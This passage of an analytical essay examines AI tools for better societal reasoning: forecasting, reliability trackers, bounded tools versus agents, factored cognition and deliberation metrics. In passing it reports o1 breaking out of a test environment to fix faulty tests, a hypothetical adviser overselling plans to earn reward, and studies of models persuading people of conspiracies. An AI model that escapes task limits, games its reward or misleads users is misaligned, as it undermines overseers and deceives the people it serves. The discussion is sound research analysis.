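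Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so Finnveden concludes that either catastrophe would mostly result from avoidable mistakes. He writes that his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

This is one researcher's judgment, and it assumes that leaders who understood the danger would act on it, but the countries in the prisoner's dilemma drop their bans even though they understand everything. It also assumes that most people underestimate the danger. If the danger is small, better reasoning might keep the minister from renewing a needless ban, which would be useful but wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the tools may help least with the mistake that most worries Finnveden.

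Supporters also think early choices will be hard to undo. People need fairly good judgment to recognise better ways of reasoning, so a society that reasons badly may reject the tools that would help it. Reputations take years to build, which favours whoever starts first. Some people may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and never learn that one of those views was correct.

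Finnveden also argues that timing matters. Today neither the minister nor her opponents know what a well-tested AI adviser would conclude about her ban, so both might agree to take its method seriously. Once they know its conclusion, whoever dislikes it has a reason to call the method unreliable. If he is right, people should agree on how to test such advisers before asking them about anything controversial.

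Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) applies a similar idea to honesty. When most public figures are honest, a lie shocks people and they think it worth exposing, but hardly anyone bothers to expose lies when lying is common.

A small model with invented numbers shows how both situations can last. Suppose a lie is worth 10 points to a politician, and being exposed costs 40 points multiplied by the share of politicians who are usually honest. The average cost of lying then depends on how often lies are exposed:

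| | 25% exposed | 40% exposed | 90% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of politicians are honest | 9 | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| 30% of politicians are honest | 3 | 4.8 | 10.8 |

When 40% of lies are exposed, politicians benefit from lying in the dishonest society but not in the honest one, so they have no reason to change in either. If a tool raised exposure to 90%, politicians would be better off honest in both. As more politicians in the dishonest society became honest, the penalty for lying there would grow, and that society might stay honest even if the tool later got worse. But if AI-generated fakes cut exposure to 25%, politicians would benefit from lying even in the honest society. The model supports the claim that early changes can matter a great deal, but it doesn't support predictions that AI will push societies towards honesty.

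### Understanding faster than building

Finnveden would like AI to improve at forecasting, policy analysis, philosophy and other ways of understanding the world faster than it improves at building new technologies. He suspects, but is not confident, that this would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse.

It may be possible to help understanding more than building, because the two kinds of work differ. An engineer can usually test whether a device works, whereas a policy analyst may wait years to learn whether she was right. Building also tends to allow more precise mathematics and to be less political. Research on getting reliable answers where feedback is poor should therefore help understanding more.

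Finnveden proposes using forecasts of events up to a year away to learn how to answer longer-range questions. Researchers would find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate forecasts, then rely on those kinds of argument for questions that nobody can check for decades. A separate team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible and see whether people noticed. If people made terrible forecasts with its advice, they would have little reason to trust such an adviser on longer-range questions.

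However, the difference in feedback also makes the goal harder to reach. Companies can train models cheaply on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, so AI is likely to improve faster at building technology than at work that is harder to check, unless somebody funds that work. Better forecasting may also help companies choose which technologies to build. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving considered the risk that its grants would speed up AI in general, but judged in its *Request for Proposals* that the benefits were probably larger, partly because the sums were modest.

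### Two tools in detail

Forethought's reliability tracker would rate public figures on what they have said before. For the head of an AI company, it might work like this:

1. Software collects her public statements and takes a sample of specific claims.
2. It sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. A language model checks the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what she did.
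4. A browser add-on shows a score for each type of claim, with the evidence behind it. Readers might learn that she is reliable about her products but usually wrong about release dates.

Forethought thinks that developers could more or less build this today, for anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars per person. It expects some mistakes but thinks the ratings could still be informative.

Some arithmetic suggests that this is right about the ratings but not about individual statements. Suppose the software judges 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones correctly. Out of 1,000 claims, one person makes 20 false ones and another makes 200:

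| | Careful speaker | Careless speaker |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 19 | 190 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 6.8% | 23% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 83% |

The tracker easily distinguishes the two speakers, but nearly three quarters of its accusations against the careful one are wrong. A newspaper could use the overall scores but would have to check each accusation before printing it.

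Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That could make the tracker more popular but less useful, because the minister's supporters and opponents would each see the score they expected, and a lie would not lower her score for everyone. Anyone can also get a good record by saying only obvious things, so Forethought would measure whether people say anything interesting. It would also check whether they delete claims that turned out badly.

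The second tool, from Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), is scenario planning on demand. Organisations usually explore possible futures in workshops, which are slow and expensive. With this tool, the minister would enter her plan to let the ban lapse and a few details, such as how much warning companies get. The software would identify the main actors, and language models would simulate what each government or company does month by month. Another model, the "game master", would judge the results. After hundreds of runs, the software would report common outcomes and turning points, and the minister could ask what happens if she changes the plan. Since the actors exist only inside the simulation, this could still be a bounded tool.

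The results aren't a forecast, because any bias in the game master affects every run. If 300 of 500 runs end in a race between countries, the random error on that 60% is only about 2 percentage points. But if the game master treats governments as more aggressive than they really are, the true chance could be 30%, and adding runs would reduce only the random error.

Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Researchers could test the method on past crises with models trained only on earlier documents, but web pages are often updated after their original date, which can reveal the outcome. Until such tests succeed, the tool is more useful for finding possibilities the minister has missed than for estimating how likely they are.

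### Does AI persuade people of truths more easily?

These plans would work better if AI were better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, which Finnveden calls asymmetric persuasion. He cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which models seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth.

The best-known encouraging result is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in Science by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

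That is impressive, because many researchers had thought that facts rarely move conspiracy believers. But the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for them. Costello and other colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. GPT-4o was also much less able to promote conspiracy theories when it was told to use only accurate information.

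*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims did the persuading, since a model pushed to state more facts may run out of true ones. Still, a company or campaign that trains a model only to persuade should expect it to become less truthful.

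The advantage of truth therefore seems to depend on whether someone requires the AI to be accurate. That matters more as AI becomes more persuasive, and extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Finnveden suggests some ways to give truth an advantage. Independent evaluators could publish how often each chatbot makes false statements and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. The law could forbid companies from paying developers to bias a chatbot in the companies' favour. He is more cautious about laws against blatant falsehoods, because a government could use them to enforce its own political views.

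### Who pays for it

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expresses hope for support from AI companies, governments and major philanthropists. The known grants are much smaller than that list of backers suggests.

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years. It wanted to avoid encouraging AI that could be agentic or deceptive, so in effect it mostly sought bounded tools. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned.

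That was a setback, but Coefficient Giving has not abandoned the subject. In March it was still inviting applications for courses, fellowships and events on AI for epistemics, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington. The funder also uses forecasting in its own work, so it presumably still thinks forecasts are useful.

The Future of Life Foundation has funded people who might build the tools. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows stipends of $25,000–50,000 to develop pilot projects over 12 weeks, from July to October 2025. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several of those projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support, but further fellowships are uncertain. Its support shows that the foundation thought some of the work promising, but not yet that the tools improve anyone's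 reasoning.

Smaller grants come from the Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists a second group of 24 recipients, who get $1,000–10,000 each, or at most $240,000 in total. Each grant is enough to build a prototype but not to run a large trial of whether it works.

Governments have paid for related work under other names. The United States allocated more than $100 million to research under its CREATE programme, at least ten times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend, and the British government built Consult itself. Public funders may therefore be better able to pay for the AI-for-epistemics programme, but most of CREATE's systems did not continue past its first phase.

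### Won't companies build the tools anyway?

Philanthropists may be wasting their money if companies will build these tools anyway. Coefficient Giving replies that companies have good reason to stop chatbots from inventing court cases, because customers notice, but less reason to fix subtle biases that don't hurt sales. Finnveden accepts part of the objection and advises against building anything that industry has a strong incentive to build better.

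The reply is weaker for forecasting, where startups have raised millions of dollars and hedge funds are eager customers. It is stronger for AI tools that criticise moral arguments, because a company may earn more from a tool that flatters its users than from one that criticises them severely. Philanthropic money probably does more good funding these tools, or testing commercial products. Forethought proposes "flip tests", in which researchers swap the organisations named in otherwise identical scenarios to see whether a chatbot favours its own maker. These tests cost little to run, and developers have an obvious reason not to publish a bad result.

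### Who will use them, and for what?

A more serious objection is that people lack the motivation to use better tools. When Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed notes on every website, a software developer replied that large numbers of people almost never adopt browser extensions. Even ad blockers, which appeal to nearly everyone, have reached only about 30% of internet users after decades. Another reader suggested building the tools into AI assistants. That would help with distribution, but someone would still have to persuade the companies or their users.

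Forethought replies that most people needn't choose the tools themselves, because platforms can build them in or experts can use them on everyone's behalf, as weather forecasters use satellites. That also makes cost less of a problem. Forethought calculates that checking the rhetoric in an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens (fragments of text) and cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars. Hardly anyone would pay that for every hour of reading, but a newspaper could check each article once for all its readers.

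Forethought notes that somebody inside an organisation must risk their own reputation to get a tool adopted there. This fits what happened to the American intelligence agencies' prediction market. Finnveden is more optimistic about AI forecasting because AI developers are used to scoring their systems, and because AI's advantage over human experts will eventually be too large for organisations to ignore. But a large advantage also gives experts more reason to feel threatened, and many may resist until they see a rival gain from using the tool.

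The tools could also serve manipulators. A company could revise its advertisements until they passed a rhetoric checker, without making them any more honest. Forethought worries that rich organisations could buy better foresight than their rivals and use it to outmanoeuvre them. It thinks wide access would help and expects the overall effect to be positive, but says people should revisit that judgement. Wide access is only a partial answer, because spreading a lie can be much easier than getting everyone who heard it to check it.

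In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects epistemic tools to become easier to build. Two years earlier, weak language models were the main obstacle. Now many useful tools could work with existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power may be able to make powerful versions quickly. The difficulty will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools lead to the truth on questions whose answers are hard to check.

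Forethought is particularly worried about two outcomes. First, a tool might mislead people on a question such as whether an AI system is conscious, without anyone being able to tell. Forethought admits that it has no clear solution to this. Second, a mediocre tool might become popular early and keep its users by recommending itself over better rivals. To guard against this, Forethought would make tools open to inspection and have independent organisations evaluate them.

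A world that limited AI to bounded tools would probably build them more slowly, because it would lack the autonomous researchers that Forethought expects to speed up the work. The delay may matter less if many useful tools can already run on existing models. People could spend the extra time testing those tools and persuading institutions to use them, and faster programming would do little to speed up either task.

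## Whether wise judgment can be divided into tasks for bounded tools

The tools in the AI-for-epistemics programme, like those already in use, each take over one part of somebody's judgment. If people could divide all of wise judgment into such parts, a society might get most of the benefit of a brilliant general adviser without building one. In the cases so far, software and people have shared the work roughly like this:

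| Tool | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| SWARM | Displayed and ranked rival drafts | Wrote, criticised and rated them |
| AI forecasters | Found evidence and estimated probabilities | Wrote the question and decided what to do with the answer |
| Habermas Machine | Drafted statements and predicted who would like them | Gave opinions, criticised drafts and voted |
| Consult | Proposed themes and sorted replies | Asked the questions and corrected the themes |
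| Machine translation | Turned one text into another | Had to notice when a word changed the argument |
| AI critics | Checked consistency and looked for counterexamples | Chose which principle to give up |
| Community Notes | Drafted many notes and selected those with cross-party support | Wrote other notes and did all the rating |

Mostly, people still chose the question, weighed values, noticed what was missing and decided when to stop. But a language model wrote the Habermas Machine's questions, and X's Community Writer chooses which posts to correct and deletes notes that look likely to fail.

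The jobs that people kept can look small and still involve much of the judgment. Astral Codex Ten points out that before anyone can forecast whether colds will halve, somebody has to say whether that means half as many colds or half as many people catching one. A forecast of "serious accidents" under the minister's ban also needs a definition. Whoever writes the question has to decide whether a fraud counts if an AI system empties a million bank accounts but nobody dies, and that decision is partly moral.

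### Services and scientists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case for dividing work among bounded tools. Drexler expects AI to grow into a large collection of services that together could do anything people might want from a single superintelligent agent, and calls this comprehensive AI services. In engineering, for example, one service would discuss with customers what they want, a second would turn the conversation into a specification, and others would generate, simulate and score designs. Human engineers already divide the work in much this way. No service would have the task of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world.

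For a decision like the minister's, the software would present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave out any option that another beats in every respect. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by letting it decide.

An adviser could still manipulate the choice. Suppose plan A would save 100 lives and a minister has a 10% chance of accepting it, while plan B would save 40 and has an 80% chance of being accepted. If developers reward the adviser for lives saved, it does better by proposing B, which saves 32 lives on average against A's 10, or by learning to oversell A. Drexler would instead reward it for the lives a plan would save if the minister accepted it, so A scores 100 and B scores 40 however persuasive the adviser is. He concedes that developers who compete for customers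 may reward appealing advice anyway.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides judgment differently, separating understanding the world from acting in it. Its proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the data it has seen. An inference machine then uses those theories, weighted by plausibility, to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. An ordinary language model that has read many claims that bans fail may simply repeat them. Scientist AI would treat the claims as evidence of what people say, and separately estimate the probability that bans fail.

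A forecast can also influence the event it predicts, as when a poll changes an election. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist. That is safer but somewhat less useful to a minister, who has to act in a world where people have read the forecast.

LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, bases its design on the principle that understanding can be separated from any preference about what happens in the world. The minister would learn how likely her ban is to prevent an accident, and would have to decide for herself how much preventing it matters. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design in July. But a proof that a predictor has no goals of its own wouldn't show that it understands politics.

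### Experiments with factored cognition

Both proposals depend on somebody dividing hard questions well. Researchers have studied this as factored cognition, splitting a question into smaller questions that different people, or copies of a model, answer without seeing the rest. For instance, one might check whether a cited accident happened, while another checks whether a conclusion follows from two given sentences.

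In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research nonprofit Ought tried dividing judgment among people. Each participant judged a single step of an argument about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they disagreed about individual steps so often that Ought called the method brittle, even for these short arguments.

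Small errors add up quickly in such a scheme. If each judge wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, a sound argument with ten steps passes only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With three judges per step and a majority vote, it passes about 75% of the time. This assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, which three copies of one model probably wouldn't.

Dividing questions into parts has worked better with language models on narrow tasks. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought split up questions about scientific papers, looked at where the answers went wrong, and improved the split. On the task of describing the placebo in a medical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, partly because people kept revising the split.

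*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) shows that dividing a task can lose details that matter to the whole. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. The results were sensible but matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 20, and someone summarising chapter 2 alone would have no reason to keep it.

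Today's models can read a whole book at once, so there is less need to split it into parts. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects future AI forecasters to move freely between different kinds of considerations instead of following fixed steps. He still wants experiments on which ways of splitting an argument help people reach the truth, because a person who can't judge a long argument as a whole can often spot-check its parts. If he is right, splitting up a question will become less important for finding the answer and more important for checking it.

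### When correct parts contradict each other

A group can answer every part of a question carefully and still end up with a contradiction. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara agree that the government should renew the ban if larger AI systems are dangerous and the ban stops people from building them, but not otherwise. They vote on each claim:

| | Larger systems are dangerous | The ban stops people building them | Renew the ban |
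|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person is consistent, but two out of three accept each premise and two reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When claims are connected as they are here, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, counts everyone equally, and settles every claim in the same way, using only people's opinions on that claim.

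So one tool could correctly report that each premise has majority support, and another could correctly report that most people oppose the ban. Software could easily detect the contradiction, but somebody would have to decide whether to follow the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion. Suppose each person judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently. The group then renews the ban this often:

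| What is true | Following the votes on the premises | Following the vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise | 17% | 11% |
| Neither premise | 5% | 2% |

Following the votes on the premises, rather than the vote on the conclusion, makes the group more likely to renew the ban whether or not it is justified. The choice of method therefore depends on whether it would be worse to renew an unjustified ban or to drop a justified one. That is a value judgment about the whole question, so it gets overlooked if each tool handles only one claim. The group should make this judgment before anyone knows the votes, or people will choose whichever method gives the result they want.

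### Knowing which considerations matter

Every tool could do its task well while nobody asks whether the ban's exemption for medical research would let a company train any system it likes. Aristotle called the ability to see what matters in a particular situation practical wisdom. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but rarely have practical wisdom, because it takes experience of particular cases. Any general rule will sometimes fit badly, and he compared good judgment in such cases to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

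Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2024) develop a modern version of this idea in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*. They define wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that are, for example, ambiguous, new or radically uncertain. This requires both strategies for the task itself and metacognition, which means reflecting on and regulating one's own thinking. A wise person recognises the limits of her knowledge, considers other perspectives and adapts to the context. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI research has concentrated on task strategies and neglected metacognition.

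Some of the work of wise judgment can be divided into tasks for tools. An official can routinely ask a tool what her analysis has missed. If it returns 30 suggestions, she then has to judge which ones matter. She could give that task to another tool, but at some point somebody has to stop checking and decide, as people do when they reason without software.

Software can also notice things that nobody told it to look for. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting system estimating whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. In one run, the system first put the chance at 5%, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the estimate to 65% after finding a presidential order and learning that Google Maps had changed the name. It then discovered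 that WorldAtlas uses fixed images, which sites can take years to update, and lowered the estimate to 28%.

That is a small example of finding the consideration that matters, but the five runs averaged 57%, so combining them reduced the insight's influence. The question was also precise, and someone else had chosen it.

Agents have done worse on open-ended work. In 2026 researchers gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents' failings included misjudging what would be worth publishing and struggling to back out of dead ends. Two projects are a tiny sample, but the work the agents did badly closely resembles the jobs that people kept in the first table.

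### The pressure on tools to become agents

People may hand over the remaining jobs anyway. Gwern gives an economic reason: human approval takes time. If people account for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and removing the people becomes more tempting as the software improves. In chess played by human–computer teams, people at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among the software's suggestions, and eventually they contributed little beyond preparing the openings.

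Drexler answers that speed matters much less in strategy than in tactics. A missile defence system can't wait for a committee, but a government has months to decide about a five-year ban, and it can approve in advance how to respond to emergencies. This seems right about the decision itself. It is less reassuring about the hundreds of smaller choices that shape it, such as which objections the minister sees, because her officials may hand those choices over to AI one at a time to save effort.

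Commercial pressure adds to the problem. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that companies want to sell agents and that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix faulty tests. This incident shows that a model can go beyond the limits of its assigned task to finish it, but one case can't show how common this is.

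Gwern's second argument is that agents think better than tools. A system learns more if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each problem and what to search for. AlphaGo started by learning to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman only after it played against itself. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by taking no action except to answer.

*Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses all its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of her most valuable resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. She can refuse, but only if she notices what the plan involves.

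### Agency in research and agency in the world

By the definitions used here, Murphy's forecaster is an agent while it works, but it only gathers or organises information. At each step it can search the web, open a page, summarise its findings, look up data or submit a probability, and after ten steps the program forces it to answer. FutureSearch's system uses subagents to do the same kind of work on a larger scale. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) treats such research as a typical use of general-purpose agents.

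A system with agency in research chooses what to look for, what to read and when it has read enough. A system with agency in the world can also send messages, spend money, publish things or make changes to somebody else's computer. A bounded tool can have agency in research within a single request, but it can act in the world only if a person decides on each action.

This distinction leaves the user free to reject the answer. If the forecaster makes a mistake, the only immediate result is that the minister has a wrong number. The distinction also preserves most of the advantages in Gwern's second argument, since a system can choose its examples, think for longer or play a million simulated games without affecting anything outside its own computer, and forecasters can keep their scaffolds. It does not address his economic argument, which is about who makes the decision.

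Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. A research agent has intelligence and goals but very few affordances. That is weaker protection than they want from Scientist AI, which is also supposed to have no goals, so safety depends heavily on how strictly developers limit the agent's affordances. Developers could give the agent a saved copy of the web, no passwords and a short list of permitted actions, and record every step.

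Some research can't avoid affecting the world. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems connected to automated laboratories that design experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next ones. Under the rule above, a person would have to approve each experiment, or at least each narrowly defined batch, which would slow the work. Research on public opinion is also awkward because the people being studied are the ones who decide. An AI that interviews citizens about the ban is collecting information, but its questions may change their minds.

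A user can also build an agent out of a non-agentic tool. Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next and have other software carry out each answer. They propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for danger, but say that technical measures also need to be backed by laws and treaties.

### The price of limiting generality

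A second limit on bounded tools is that they may not surpass people across the full range of tasks. Neither Drexler nor Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. Each of Drexler's services could be superhuman, so a ministry that had one for every task would have superhuman generality even if no single product did. Regulators would have to assess what the whole collection can do.

Language models make the limit harder to apply. Drexler pictured mostly specialised systems, but a single general model can now translate a speech, summarise the replies, estimate a probability or criticise an argument, depending on its instructions. In some of these tasks the best systems already match or beat skilled people. There is no agreement on how many such tasks count as "the full range", so a model could pass the limit gradually, without any single improvement looking alarming.

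Limiting what systems may *know* would make them much less useful. Drexler points out that even translation benefits from broad knowledge of the world, and a translator that knew nothing about farming would be more likely to turn "foot and mouth disease" into "football". Limiting how far systems surpass people would reduce their usefulness less, because they could still know hundreds of subjects as well as a capable person does, and people could consult specialised tools for the rest.

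Dividing judgment among narrow tools would mainly lose insights that are hard to find but easy to check. A superhuman general system might spot a loophole in the ban that involves chip design, trade law and hospital accounting, which three ordinary experts could then confirm. Narrow tools might never find it. The loss is smaller for claims that people can't check, such as a verdict on what we owe to future generations.

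Developers could try to keep the benefit by building the general system and selling only narrow products based on it. But anyone who stole the general system could run it without the restrictions.

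## How to measure whether a society judges more wisely

Nobody can say how much bounded tools improve a society's judgment without a way to measure that judgment. Researchers have measures for individuals, texts, discussions and whole countries, but a society could score well on all of them and still decide badly.

### People and what they write

The psychologist Igor Grossmann, who co-wrote the account of wise machines described earlier, also helped develop the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (2018). Respondents recall a recent conflict, such as an argument with a colleague, and rate how much they did things like consider the other person's perspective, recognise the limits of their own knowledge and look for a compromise. People find it harder to flatter themselves about one event than in general, but they are still grading themselves. The minister might also reason humbly about a quarrel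 with her deputy but dogmatically about her ban.

Integrative complexity, which Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed as a measure of political texts, avoids self-report. Trained coders score a passage from 1 to 7 for how many sides of an issue the writer recognises and how well the writer connects them. These invented sentences would score roughly as follows:

| Score | What the minister says |
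|---|---|
| 1 | "Larger AI systems are dangerous, so we must renew the ban." |
| 3 | "The ban makes an accident less likely, but it slows medical research." |
| 5 | "The longer the ban lasts, the more medical research it costs us, so its length should depend on how fast research on control is going." |

In 1977 Suedfeld and Tetlock compared leaders' messages during five international crises. The messages were less complex in the two that ended in war (1914 and 1950) than in the three that ended peacefully. Simple thinking may have contributed to the wars, but leaders who have already decided to fight may have less reason to discuss both sides.

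A complex argument can also be morally worse than a simple one. In 1994 Tetlock and two colleagues scored American politicians from before the Civil War for complexity, and moderates who would tolerate slavery where it already existed scored higher than abolitionists. Language models add another problem, because a minister's speechwriter can now ask for a paragraph that would score 5 even if the minister has not thought about any trade-off.

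Expert ratings come closer to judging whether reasoning is sound. American intelligence agencies have a scale for rating reports on criteria such as how well they explain uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue logically. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had postgraduate students use a simplified version to rate reports from the SWARM platform. Agreement among untrained raters was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.61 in another group that first practised on a sample report for 45 minutes.

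Part of this apparently large gain from a short exercise would probably have occurred without any training, because the second experiment used only reports on which the first raters had agreed least. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure also runs from below zero to 0.89. The trained raters still disagreed considerably about how logical the arguments were, and Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should rate a report alone. They didn't test whether highly rated reports were more accurate, though Marcoci's 2023 study of expert raters found an imperfect link.

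### Discussions

The Discourse Quality Index, introduced in 2003, scores speeches in a debate. Coders check whether speakers give reasons for their demands, treat other people and their arguments with respect, and propose compromises. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a thesis that tests whether AI could do the coding, describes human coding as slow, costly and inconsistent between research teams. Most studies therefore cover only a few thousand speeches.

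The index's main weakness is that people can be polite and give reasons without changing how anyone thinks, and cheaper coding wouldn't fix that. A committee debating the minister's ban could score well if every member made a courteous, well-argued speech and ignored everyone else's.

Agreement is no better as a measure. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave groups of AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a well-known logic puzzle. In the most closely matched comparisons, the AI groups reached consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao altered the puzzle so that the models couldn't have memorised the solution, groups of reasoning models agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

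### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether people's disagreements make sense in light of their reasons. If two people hold similar views about the considerations that bear on a decision, they should also rank the policies similarly. If they see the considerations very differently, they should disagree about the policies to about the same degree. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculate it like this:

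1. Each person privately rates 20–40 statements about the issue, such as "Other countries will ignore the ban", and ranks a smaller set of policies.
2. For every pair of people, software calculates how similar their ratings of the statements are. It uses a correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.
3. It does the same for their policy rankings.
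4. It finds the gap between the two correlations for each pair, and averages the gaps over all pairs.

As Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the formula, the result is equivalent to

DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each rank four considerations and four policies on the AI ban. Before they talk, they rank the policies like this:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
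| Renew for five years | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Renew for two years | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace the ban with licences | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Let the ban lapse | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Ann's and Ben's ranks differ by 2, 1, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and with four items the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of that sum, which is 0. Yet their views on the considerations are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.8, so something in Ben's reasoning is inconsistent.

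During the discussion Ben realises that his concerns support some kind of ban. He keeps the two-year renewal first but moves the five-year renewal up to second, licences to third and letting the ban lapse to last. Nobody changes their view of the considerations:

| Pair | Considerations | Policies before | Gap before | Policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
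| Ann and Cara | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | | | **0.47** | | **0.13** |

The index rises from 0.07 to 0.73, even though Ben and Cara disagree more about policy than before. A measure of consensus would not have shown most of this improvement.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16. The largest change they describe, from −0.07 to 0.49, came from an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors began with fairly similar views of the considerations but very different policy preferences, which the researchers blame on misleading political campaigns. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys.

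This is good evidence that deliberation can make people's preferences fit their reasons better, though the main analysis included only 387 of the forums' 722 participants, and all the forums were in Western countries. The forums that improved most had spent time building the group at the start, for example by letting members write their own rules for discussion. Without such preparation, expecting to influence policy directly seemed to make members reason worse about complex issues. That matters for a citizens' panel on the AI ban, because the issue would be complex and the panel might well decide policy.

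The index can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If Ann, Ben and Cara gave identical answers based on the same false belief, every gap would be zero and they would get a perfect score of 1. The score also depends on which statements the researchers put in the survey and which version of the formula they use. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers an original and an adjusted version, so researchers should say which they will use before they see the data. The package can also check a result against chance by shuffling the data thousands of times and recalculating the index.

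### Language models on the same scale

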